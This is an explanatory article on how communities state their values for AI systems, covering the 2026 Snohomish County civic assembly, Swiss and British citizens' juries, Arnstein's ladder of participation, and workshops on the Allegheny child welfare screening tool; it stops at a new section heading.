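# How communities state what they expect of AI systems: eliciting values on fairness, privacy and human oversight

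## What it means to ask residents for their values

Value elicitation is any structured way of getting people to say what matters to them about a system, and why. Public bodies and developers increasingly use it for artificial intelligence (AI). They ask the people a system affects which values it should respect, then try to turn the answers into standards for testing it.

Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked residents for their values on AI in the spring of 2026. The county already used licence plate cameras, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool called Cora, which helps 911 operators work out what to ask a caller. Over three weekends, 29 randomly selected residents studied these and the county's other tools and wrote policy proposals. The radio station KNKX reported in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) that their recommendations included having humans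 always make final decisions. Few people would object to that recommendation, but it is hard to test a system against it because it doesn't specify which decisions it covers or how much of the work a machine may do before a human steps in.

### Whom to ask

An organiser has to choose the participants before asking them anything, and the choice depends on what the answers are for. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, traces much of the confusion in the field to separate traditions that now share one name. Citizens' assemblies come from political philosophy, and their organisers draw a random sample that mirrors the population because they want a legitimate way of deciding on the public's behalf. Young worries that such groups reason very abstractly, and that people with little at stake dilute the concerns of those with a great deal at stake. For example, a panel of 29 may well include nobody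 who has been harmed by an automated score.

Young would start with the people most likely to be harmed by a system because of their identity, occupation or income. This is partly a matter of justice, since they carry the risk, and partly a matter of knowledge. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, gives an example from city planning in Denver. Planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare cheque, so planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. A random sample of Denver residents would have been less likely to produce this solution. However, a group of affected people does not represent everyone, as Young concedes, and methods that rely on long local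 partnerships are hard to apply to a commercial product used in many places.

The remaining option is to ask every stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the system, including the staff who will run it and the agency that pays for it. The reason for this option is workability, since staff know which rules an office can follow. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) also holds that only extensive and diverse involvement has a chance of anticipating a reliably complete range of values. Workability can conflict with legitimacy. In Snohomish, the county executive kept employees out of the assembly to protect its independence, but KNKX quotes a councilmember who had sponsored the assembly and would have liked employees to be included.

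The term "stakeholder" also has no clear boundary. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without interacting with it. Their example is medical records software, whose designers often focused on insurers, hospitals and doctors and gave too little thought to patients. The distinction is useful, but *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that in theory everyone on the planet could be an indirect stakeholder, so the researcher has to choose whom to include. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) proposes giving priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and to large groups who are moderately affected. Someone must still judge what counts as a strong effect, usually before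 hearing from any stakeholders.

### From a preference to a benchmark

Friedman and colleagues define a value as what a person or group considers important in life, which can include anything from clean air to morning tea. A preference is narrower. It is a liking for one option over another, and a person may have no reason for it. The table shows how the statement "a person should decide" could go from a preference to a testable standard in an imaginary county that screens benefit claims with a program.

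| Form | Meaning | "A person should decide" |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A liking for one option over another | A resident would rather have an official than a program rule on a claim. |
| Value | What the resident holds important, and why | Somebody must answer for a refusal. |
| Criterion | One named quality on which to judge the system | Whether an official with the power to overrule the program makes each refusal. |
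| Design requirement | What the system must or must not do to meet the criterion | The program must not send a refusal until a named official has read the file and recorded reasons. |
| Design benchmark | A criterion with a measure, a threshold and a consequence | In a yearly audit of 200 refusals, at least 195 carry such reasons. Below that, the county suspends the program. |

Each row of the table specifies something the resident left open, and the row for the value specifies the most. Another resident might say the same thing because they believe officials make fewer mistakes. The county should then measure whether human review lowers the error rate. The benchmark in the table would not work for this resident, because an official could pass it by writing careful reasons for wrong refusals. A third resident might want another person to hear them out, which neither measure captures. An interviewer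 who records the preference without the reason cannot know which benchmark to build.

Fairness, privacy and human oversight are the values that come up most often in this setting, and residents need to be asked what they mean by each. Fairness concerns how a system distributes its benefits, burdens and mistakes. It can mean equal error rates for different groups, equal shares of favourable decisions, or more help for those who start with less. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes diverse notions of fairness that a single metric can hardly express, and notes that stakeholders often understand fairness differently from AI experts. A tester who uses the usual metric may therefore correctly measure a kind of fairness that nobody asked for.

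Privacy covers what a system collects about people, who sees it, for what purpose and for how long. It also matters to people who never use the system. In one case that Friedman and colleagues describe, researchers gave office workers a large screen with a live view of a public plaza, then realised that the people crossing the plaza were affected too. They surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men objected to the camera, whether one person was watching or millions, and a check on data security alone would have missed these objections.

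Human oversight means arrangements for a person to review, override, stop or answer for what an AI system does, and public bodies already use the term in more than one sense. Dailyfly's *Washington's AI Task Force Releases Interim Policy Recommendations* lists two: qualified professionals should make clinical decisions, and police should verify the accuracy of reports written with AI. *Wasatch County sets artificial intelligence use guardrails* (Doerfler, 2026) reports that the Utah county has also chosen verification. The two duties call for different tests, because one can test a checker by planting errors in a draft and counting how many the person catches, while testing a decider is more a matter of finding out whether the person had the authority, time and information to reach a different result.

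### Unions, planners and designers

Asking residents for their values has roots in Scandinavian labour relations. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union set up its own research on computers at work with Kristen Nygaard, co-developer of the first object-oriented programming language (Kuhn and Winograd, *Participatory Design*, 1996). Much as in a modern elicitation study, researchers planned to survey the union's goals and derive demands on computer systems from the results. Ehn, a researcher on the later projects, explains in *Scandinavian Design* that this failed because the union had no settled goals in this area and its people could not apply the findings in the factories. Local unions then chose the problems, and groups of members met at least twice a week to investigate them with the researchers' help. The best-known outcome was a set of "data agreements", a local one in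 1974 and a national one in April 1975. The national agreement required management to inform employees' representatives of decisions before putting them into effect, in language that non-specialists could follow.

A Swedish successor, the DEMOS project, shows that people's first request can be far from what they turn out to care about. Management at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro was introducing a planning system that broke each job into minute steps. The union at first wanted the researchers only to check the timings of those steps. After discussion, the union and the researchers concluded that the loss of skill on the shop floor was the bigger threat. The union then demanded a halt until it had an agreement on the system's design and use, and management officially accepted. Ehn and his colleagues openly sided with the workers and rejected the idea that conflicts in an organisation are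 misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up.

The unions had laws and collective agreements behind them, although Swedish law still let the employer make the final decision when negotiations failed. Participatory design later spread without that backing. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how large American corporations adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products at lower cost, an aim that did not require the participants to benefit.

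Arnstein's article is the standard tool for telling such cases apart. Arnstein had advised the American government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. The article ranks participation on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power residents have over the result. On the lowest rung, manipulation, officials seat residents on committees to collect their signatures. On the second, therapy, officials treat residents as the problem. In one case, a father complained that his baby had died after a hospital sent them home, and a local agency invited him to child-care sessions. Arnstein classes both rungs as non-participation.

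The next three rungs are degrees of tokenism. Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to citizens. Consultation adds surveys and hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on them. Under placation, residents may advise and hold a few seats, but officials keep the right to decide. Real power begins with partnership, where the two sides negotiate rules that neither can change alone. In Philadelphia, residents held five of 11 seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it. Delegated power gives residents the dominant say, as in New Haven, where a neighbourhood corporation held 11 of 21 seats. Citizen control is the top rung, which no Model Cities scheme reached because city councils kept final approval.

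By these definitions, the Snohomish assembly ranks no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder. The county council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the proposals, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, but it kept the power to decide. Whether this is a fault depends on how well an elected council already represents the people concerned. Arnstein answered the argument that it does represent them with the case of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that had one high school and had received no urban renewal money. Arnstein also admits that the ladder is a simplification, that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and that there might be 150 rungs in reality.

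Arnstein complained about surveys that repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the mothers had answered without knowing their options, and guessed that they were more likely to get something small. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. As in Örebro, people's first answers reflected what they believed was available.

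Value Sensitive Design, which Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s, brought these concerns into engineering practice. It combines three kinds of inquiry. In conceptual inquiry, researchers identify the stakeholders and the values at stake, and work out what each value means. In empirical inquiry, they study people, using any method from interviews to measurements of behaviour. In technical inquiry, they examine how a technology's properties help or hinder a value, or build something that supports it better.

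An early project on web browsers used all three. The researchers divided informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked existing browsers against these criteria and found that, as late as 1999, the default setting accepted every cookie (a small file by which a website recognises a visitor), and that browsers did not explain the possible harms. They modified a browser to show cookies in a sidebar as they arrived. User trials showed that too many requests for consent make people click without thinking, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its definition. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) adopts the same cycle for AI, in which prototypes are expected to expose tensions that earlier inquiry missed.

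*Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports Manders-Huits's objection that asking stakeholders for their values cannot separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims", so designers need an explicit ethical theory. The objection is sound, since a survey shows what people want and not whether they are right to want it. But somebody has to choose the theory, and if the designer does, residents lose part of their say.

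### Loss in translation, and disagreement

Two difficulties appear throughout the evidence on these methods. The first is that a statement loses content as it is turned into a standard, often because the people who made it are no longer involved. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a Los Angeles County study of a proposed wildfire tool, the research team rather than the residents wrote the design requirements. Content can also be lost before any engineer is involved, when someone paraphrases what residents said. KNKX reports that the Snohomish residents recommended that humans *always* make final decisions. Mehr Demokratie, in an article written with the help of AI, reports their recommendation as being that AI should not *exclusively* make decisions that affect citizens' rights or benefits. The second paraphrase leaves out routine decisions and would allow a clerk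 to approve a machine's decisions without reading them.

The second difficulty is that residents of one place want incompatible things, which tends to become clear when they state their wishes precisely. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any system with an audited error rate above 15 per cent, while others wanted a limit closer to 5. Their disagreement appeared only when they discussed a specific number. Discussion helps up to a point. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had Montréal residents, 12 in one study and 28 in another, judge pictures of streets. They agreed more about some plainly visible qualities than about how inclusive a street was, and structured discussion brought them closer on certain criteria without ending the disagreement.

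Value Sensitive Design has a technique for such cases called value dams and flows. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) explains that strong objection from even a small percentage of stakeholders can rule out an option (the dam), while a favourable reaction from a certain portion can be enough for one to go ahead (the flow). This protects a minority from serious harm, but it also lets a few people block what most want. The makers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates the growth of cities, avoided the choice by committing themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and for everything else letting each stakeholder pick from a large set of indicators, such as the acres of rural land lost each year. That suits a simulation, which only informs a decision. A county that must switch a system off at some error rate has to choose a single figure, even though some residents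 will disagree with it.

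## Assemblies of randomly chosen residents

In a civic assembly, randomly chosen residents hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations. Smaller versions are called citizens' juries. Snohomish County, with more than 870,000 people, became the largest American jurisdiction to hold a civic assembly. Its organisers knew of no earlier assembly on AI, although one had met in Switzerland the previous November.

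Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the Snohomish assembly with money from five foundations. Two county councilmembers, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, sponsored it. Civic Genius says that reporting by KNKX and Cascade PBS on city officials' use of ChatGPT prompted the assembly. But The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) dates the council's 3–1 vote for the plan to July 2025 and the reporting to late August, so either one of the dates is wrong or the reporting reinforced a decision the council had already made.

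### Filling 40 seats

Civic Genius wanted 40 residents for a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers posted 15,000 letters to addresses from the voter file and tax records. They delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, a tool called Panel then drew a random sample that matched the county's make-up. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, and the organisers provided childcare.

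Sources give different numbers of participants. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for a public event, describes 40 residents deliberating over three weekends, while KNKX reports 29. Barrett and Greene's account explains the difference. There were 40 places, 32 people came on the first day, and 29 worked on the final recommendations. New America's figure of "more than 1,000 hours" of collective work also fits 29 people better, since at 40 hours each they would total 1,160. So 29 is the right number for anything the assembly decided. The draw had balanced a group of 40, but more than a quarter of them were missing by the end. In a group this small, losing two or three people of similar age or background noticeably changes its make-up.

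A larger problem is that people willing to give up three weekends to AI policy aren't typical, and choosing among them by lottery doesn't change that. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) gives figures for part of this effect, from an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva. The organisers invited 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland to fill in a questionnaire. Of these, 734 did so, 177 (2.5 per cent of those invited) said they were willing and able to attend all four days, and 40 attended.

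| Share of each group | Answered (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Attended (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in Vaud, the university's own canton | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Placing themselves on the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The organisers gave volunteers from under-represented groups a higher chance of selection, which corrected some of the slant but could not make up for the 6,266 people who never answered. EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off some who felt they knew too little about AI. The final 40 also voted regularly and mostly had jobs and stable finances. Very few were unemployed, so if the group had discussed a program that screens benefit claims, hardly anyone would have had a claim it could affect.

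The Snohomish organisers respond to this worry that the usual alternative is worse. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator who used to collect planning feedback for the city of Edmonds, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners often dominate such consultations while younger working families stay away. This is a good argument for choosing an assembly over a public hearing, but a less persuasive one for choosing it over going directly to the people a system affects.

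### Three weekends

The assembly first met on the weekend of 2 May 2026 at Washington State University's campus in Everett. Members heard from academics in law and technology, leaders of AI companies, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway who was in town. The most detailed account of the assembly comes from the KNKX reporter, who played a small part in it by speaking to members and taking questions about the ChatGPT stories.

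Small groups then went through the county's list of AI tools. Besides the licence plate cameras, Copilot and Cora, it included Oracle software for planning resources and a Microsoft speech tool for training employees. Some members were surprised, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using all this. On learning about Cora, one group worried that AI would replace 911 operators entirely, although people still answer the calls. Young's concern is that randomly drawn groups reason very abstractly, and having the list probably helped with that. The Swiss assembly discussed AI in general. In their opening message, its members call for limits on how far AI systems may decide autonomously, but they don't name a system or a decision.

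On the second weekend members acted out imagined scenes. In one, a caller tried to report a heart attack to an automated operator that failed to recognise how serious it was. In another, a resident confronted an official about new data centres. Members then wrote proposals based on what they had experienced and posted them on the walls, where others added comments on sticky notes. The facilitator wanted the scenes to help people understand other points of view. The heart attack scene may also have biased the discussion against automated operators, since the county has no automated 911 operator and members saw an imagined one fail a dying caller. The organisers would have had to poll members before and after the scene to know whether it changed their minds.

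The dispute over whether to limit errors to 15 or 5 per cent arose at this stage. Members had little information to judge by, because no county employee was there to tell them how often each tool currently makes mistakes, or whether anyone keeps count. The tools also make different kinds of error. A camera may misread a plate, while Cora may prompt an operator to ask the wrong question. Someone would have to decide what counts as an error before an audit could apply either limit.

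The audit recommendation that later passed, as Barrett and Greene quote it, contains no figure. Under it, how often a system is audited depends on how risky it is, and audits should cover accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency. Another recommendation creates an oversight board, and Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, wanted the board to classify each system by risk and work out the auditing strategy. Unless a limit appears in another recommendation, the assembly dealt with its disagreement by letting the board choose the number.

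### Thirty-five recommendations and a near miss

On the last weekend, 6 and 7 June, members edited the drafts on monitors at their tables. The organisers then put each draft on a big screen, and everybody voted anonymously by phone while the running count was displayed. Hiding the count until the end would have been better, because late voters could see whether an item still needed votes.

A recommendation needed 80 per cent of the vote to pass. With 29 people voting, that was 24 votes, so any six members could block an item. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. The one unanimous proposal would have the county use AI only where it is the best solution after weighing factors such as the scale of the problem and accountability. Seven more had over 95 per cent support, meaning a single dissenter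 each.

One of these seven recommendations would require a county employee to manually check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident and to provide a way to appeal. Other successful recommendations were that humans always make final decisions, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, that the county publish a data safety plan, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. The oversight board would consist of independent technical experts, community members and county employees.

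The rule on adverse outcomes is almost a design requirement, because it specifies what triggers the duty, who has to act and what the resident gets. But it conflicts with the recommendation on final decisions. The rule would let a program approve a permit without human review and require a person to step in only if the result was bad for the applicant, while the recommendation would have a person make every final decision. Separate votes on linked items can produce such conflicts even if every voter is consistent, and whoever drafts the county's policy will have to choose between the rule and the recommendation.

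Another of the seven requires the county to tell residents immediately, in plain language or with an obvious banner, that they are dealing with an AI communication system. Residents had at first asked for more than disclosure, which doesn't get them a person to talk to. Hillary Moralez, a member deeply concerned about AI, noticed on the second weekend that nearly everybody hated AI calls, and summed up the mood as "I never want to talk to a robot."

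Near-unanimity on disclosure is also less impressive than it looks, because respondents to the Swiss questionnaire largely agreed on it without deliberating. Ninety per cent agreed that AI systems should always make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and 2 per cent disagreed. A county that only wanted to know whether residents favour disclosure could have used a survey.

Deliberation had more to contribute on jobs. The assembly fell just short of adopting a proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class". The proposal got 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one fewer than it needed. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and had joined because of strong opposition to AI, told KNKX that the item was difficult because the county couldn't justify keeping every employee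 while also paying for a system that did their work.

The final report also lists this item under "broad support", the label for proposals that won more than half the votes but less than 80 per cent. The council can therefore see that a large majority wanted this protection. One changed vote would have put it among the 35 proposals that the press and the organisers cite.

With so few voters, a result this close to the line is largely a matter of chance. If 80 per cent of all residents would support a proposal after going through the same three weekends, a random group of 29 would pass it only about 46 per cent of the time. With 70 per cent support, it would pass about 9 per cent of the time. The threshold therefore keeps out most weakly supported ideas, but it cannot reliably separate a proposal with 79 per cent support from one with 83 per cent.

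Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, gives a different reason to trust the results. Separate groups working from the same information came up with similar ideas, which suggests to Youngblood that the ideas will appeal widely. But the groups' agreement is not independent, because they had heard the same speakers and the organisers moved people from table to table. Youngblood also calls the recommendations a good representative look at how people feel about AI. They are better evidence of what residents might think after studying the subject, since some members changed their views. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who came to help the county make the most of AI, began to give more weight to its social effects, but residents who did not take part have had no such reason to change their minds.

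### The council's response

Members were to present the final report to the county council on 8 July, and Mehr Demokratie confirms that the presentation took place. According to The Herald, the council was expected to hold public hearings and then say which proposals it would or would not carry out, and why. Most consultations offer less than this, and residents can easily check whether the council has done it. Mead said in June that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that it would be disappointing if it simply filed them away.

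Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognised the assembly's work. By early December 2026 there was no public report that the council had adopted any of the 35 recommendations or given reasons for rejecting them. New America advertised Mead and Nehring as speakers at its 2 November event on the lessons of the assembly. The announcement covers what the assembly approved but no decision by the council.

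Youngblood had expected the recommendations to be easy to turn into legislation, because they didn't involve creating a new department or anything else complicated. The oversight board seems to be an exception. The council would have to appoint the board's members, probably pay them, and make sure they could examine systems the county buys from private suppliers.

### Who sets the question

Organisers can influence an assembly's results without interfering in the voting, because they choose the question and the speakers. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. This wording assumes that the county will use AI and sets the purpose. Some members had arrived wanting no AI at all. Moralez hoped at first to "basically just stop everything" but came to accept that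 this was not an option. Moralez had also learned how AI could help with translation, so some of the change was a response to evidence. But the question had excluded a ban from the start, and it's hard to know how much that mattered.

Youngblood says that members start with a blank page. They did write their own proposals, and the unanimous one makes the county justify each use of AI, which shows that members could challenge the question. But a blank page doesn't remove the influence of what people have just heard, or of what a facilitator treats as off topic.

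This last point led to open complaints. Rhodes said that facilitators were dismissive when members brought up the environment and kept steering them back to the topic. Rhodes and a few others wrote a list of environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to add it to the final report as an appendix. Youngblood counters that an assembly's remit is the specific question on which the council wants guidance, and that facilitators need to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county directly controls.

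The remit is a reasonable defence, because 40 hours is not long for more than 50 proposals. The argument about control is weaker, because the county evidently had some power over what Rhodes wanted to discuss. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* that the council paused data centre development that same June for at least six months while it worked out permanent policies. The National Civic League had also advertised discussions of environmental considerations, so members had reason to expect more such discussion.

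The absence of county staff is harder to defend. The executive's reason was independence, yet the speakers included the Dell employee and Al Hleileh, chief executive of Civic Marketplace. Barrett and Greene wrote their article in partnership with Civic Marketplace, as part of a series on government purchasing. If the aim is to keep out people with an interest in the outcome, suppliers are at least as much of a concern as the IT department. The county could have sent employees to answer questions and kept them away from the drafting and voting.

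A stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh took the opposite approach in spring 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a day-long event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public. People who run AI systems were there to explain what is practical. But a day leaves little time to learn, and nobody could present the recommendations of such a mixed group as the residents' own.

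An outside evaluation can help detect bias in the framing. Civic Genius arranged one with the North American branch of the Federation for Innovation in Democracy, which specialises in assemblies. The Herald calls it independent, but the National Civic League says the federation would also advise on the design, so it would partly be evaluating its own work.

A university's AI centre, which had an interest in the subject, ran the Swiss assembly, and the 20 proposals include long-term funding for research. That proposal would carry more weight if the assembly had had a different host, though the members may have wanted the funding anyway. In the questionnaire, 57 per cent expressed high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 10 per cent for technology companies.

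### The British juries of 2019

Two British citizens' juries had much less freedom in what they could recommend. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes their design and results. The team included staff of the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. Jurors compared three AI systems, where the more accurate a system was, the less explanation it gave of how it reached its decisions. They voted for the system they preferred in each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding who in the criminal justice system could enter a rehabilitation programme.

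In the medical cases, jurors favoured accuracy over explanation. In hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of a wrong decision on the individual and society, and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanation said that people could learn from it and improve their prospects, and that it would help humans find and correct bias. These reasons help explain the difference between the cases, since an explanation is more useful to a rejected job applicant, who can use it to write a better application, than to a stroke patient, who mainly needs a correct diagnosis.

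The same people wanted different things from AI depending on what it was used for. This is a problem for assemblies like the one in Snohomish, which voted on rules for all the county's tools at once. A single standard of explanation for a 911 aid and for software that screens job applicants would probably satisfy none of the British jurors. A county could ask a future assembly to vote separately on each kind of tool, though the assembly would have time to cover fewer kinds.

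The narrow question made the votes easy to interpret, but it presupposed a trade-off, so jurors could not choose a system that was both highly accurate and easy to explain. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* used the same set-up in a survey, telling participants that one would ideally want both but that in practice a more accurate AI is often less explainable. Anyone who believes this has a reason to give up explanation in medicine. But if an explainable system is just as accurate for some medical task, the jurors' preference for accuracy gives a hospital no reason to buy an unexplainable one.

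Using two juries is worth copying. If both reach the same verdict, it is less likely to depend on who was selected. A second group of 29 in Snohomish would have roughly doubled the cost, but it would have shown whether the vote on jobs was due to chance.

### Reasons without votes

Residents of Cambridgeshire began discussing AI in local government in November 2025, without having to vote on recommendations. The University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam, gives the interim results in *Public dialogue on AI in local government*. It commissioned a research agency, Hopkins Van Mil, which recruited 95 people to a specification rather than by lottery. The participants spent five days in an online forum, responding to fictional case studies such as software that takes notes for social workers or identifies people at risk of homelessness. Twenty-nine of them then met for a workshop.

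Participants wanted human oversight, as residents did in Snohomish, and described in more detail what it would take. They asked for a named person to be responsible for every application of AI, so that nobody could blame a mistake on the technology. They also wanted councils to set aside time for staff to check what AI produces, because people in a hurry come to rely on it and lose their own skills. An auditor could look up whether each system has a named person and how many minutes staff have to check each case.

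The dialogue has its own framing problem, since ai@cam's director and chair gave the introductory talks and ai@cam intended to use the results in choosing research projects. Participants also did not vote, which makes it hard to see how much they disagreed. The interim report attributes views to "many" or "several" participants, and says that some wanted concrete measures to protect jobs. In Snohomish, the vote on a similar question was 79 per cent, which gives a council a specific level of support to debate.

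## Interviews and workshops with the people a system is used on

An assembly drawn by lot may include hardly anyone whom a given system affects, as happened in Switzerland. Researchers who want to know what an automated score does to people's lives have to find those people and talk to them. The main studies of this kind had between 21 and 83 participants. Researchers used the sessions to explain a system in detail and ask participants what they would change about it and why.

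### How the sessions work

People who sleep outdoors, or who have lost a child to foster care, have good reasons to ignore a letter from a researcher. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied an American county where a program ranks homeless people for housing. They interviewed four county workers, five staff of non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. They reached these 12 through county workers and service providers, which is sensible but probably misses people who avoid services altogether.

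The county had published long technical reports on the program, which few participants could have used. Kuo and colleagues turned the reports into eight comic boards, one for each stage of the system's design, from defining the problem to collecting feedback. Each board opens with a few panels that set up a choice the designers faced. The next panel is blank, and the participant says what should go in it. The interviewer then reveals the last panel, which shows what the designers chose. Asking first keeps the real design from limiting people's ideas. The comics also require little reading, and their main character has no stated gender, so participants could talk about "this person" when they didn't want to talk about themselves.

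Other teams explain less to participants or show them more. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave participants 10 minutes of background with two diagrams, an hour of discussion, and 20 minutes to write down ideas. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) built an interface that let people examine the data and an algorithm's predictions while an interviewer asked what they thought was fair.

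Parents are unlikely to criticise caseworkers freely when one is in the room, so Stapleton and colleagues reserved two of their seven online workshops for parents, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped to run them. Kuo and colleagues spoke to each participant alone but passed anonymous remarks between the groups, so that a homeless person could respond to a county worker's remarks without meeting the worker.

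The researchers then analyse the transcripts by thematic coding. They label each passage with a short description of its content, called a code, and group similar codes into themes. Kuo and colleagues produced 1,023 codes from about 38 hours of recordings and grouped them into three broad themes. At least two people coded each transcript and settled disagreements by discussion, without calculating how often they had agreed. This is normal for this method, but it means readers cannot tell how different the themes would be if other people had coded the transcripts. The team later checked its reading of the quotations with the participants, which guards against the worst misunderstandings.

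### Screening families in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the child, which means the county will investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It searches government records, including criminal, health and benefits data, and scores the risk of later events such as the child's placement in foster care. The screener sees the score but still makes the decision. The score matters only for reports that don't automatically lead to an investigation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites an American Civil Liberties Union survey which found that 26 states had considered such tools by 2021.

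Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops on this kind of tool with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers. They found that general distrust of the child welfare system contributed a great deal to people's discomfort with algorithms. Chouldechova (2020), in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, reports that in one scenario participants approved of an agency offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat if the agency told a mother that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child. They saw 4 in 5 as a bigger threat, and they wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

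Brown and colleagues recommend greater transparency and better communication. But in the scenario, people objected to telling the mother her odds, which is a form of transparency. An agency might conclude that it should use the tool without telling families, which would give them a better reason for distrust than they had before.

Two of the study's five authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, had helped to develop the Allegheny tool. According to Stapleton and colleagues, the team worked with a child welfare agency and asked about specific design choices, not about whether the agency should have a tool at all.

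Stapleton and colleagues, who worked independently of any agency, asked in a survey whether current tools would lead to better outcomes. Their 35 participants were mostly parents who had been through the system and people who worked in it, and many were both. Of the 32 who answered the question, 19 thought the tools would not lead to better outcomes, five thought they would and eight were neutral.

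Many of their objections concerned poverty. A family that claims benefits appears in government records, and a tool built on those records can treat this as a sign of danger. One parent described going on welfare after a partner left: "Basically to survive, I get a stigma." Another participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, argued that six past cases on a family's file mean the agency failed to help six times, which would make the file a record of the agency's conduct at least as much as the parents'.

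These two complaints call for different remedies. The first is that the score counts benefits or postcodes against a family. Designers can remove those items, as several participants wanted, but this may achieve less than they hoped, since past reports to the agency also reflect where a family lives and how many officials see it. The second is that the agency responds to hardship with an investigation when the family needed money or childcare, which no choice of data would fix. One county's caseworker noted that foster parents there received at least $1,000 a month for a child, while a mother on welfare got $300 to $400 in total. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that design workshops have consistently faulted child welfare algorithms for predicting maltreatment and leaving out a family's strengths.

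Participants disagreed about what to do instead. Some wanted to use the same predictions to decide who gets help first. Others feared this would bring more families to the agency's attention, and one parent said people already hide their struggles to avoid it. Two child welfare workers wanted to keep the tools but abolish the agency, which one parent wanted to reform, without the tools. Several participants wanted to spend the money on families directly, or on smaller caseloads and better training. One official thought a tool with the right data could reduce workers' biases in the time larger reforms would take.

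The survey figures are weak evidence of how common these views are. Thirteen participants came through an organisation that trains parents as advocates, and most of the others through contacts in child welfare and schools of social work. Few had been in foster care themselves, and children, whom the system exists to protect, could not take part. A county should not read 19 out of 32 as 59 per cent of parents, but it can act on the reasons participants gave without knowing how many people share them. For example, if six old cases do show six failures to help, the score has a problem even if only one person noticed it.

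Stapleton and colleagues were free to ask whether a tool should exist, but they acknowledge that agencies have no reason to listen to them. Getting an answer into the official record doesn't guarantee that agencies will act on it either. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that institutions record community input in ways that filter out demands not to deploy a system, basing this partly on Allegheny's own documents.

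### Ranking people for housing

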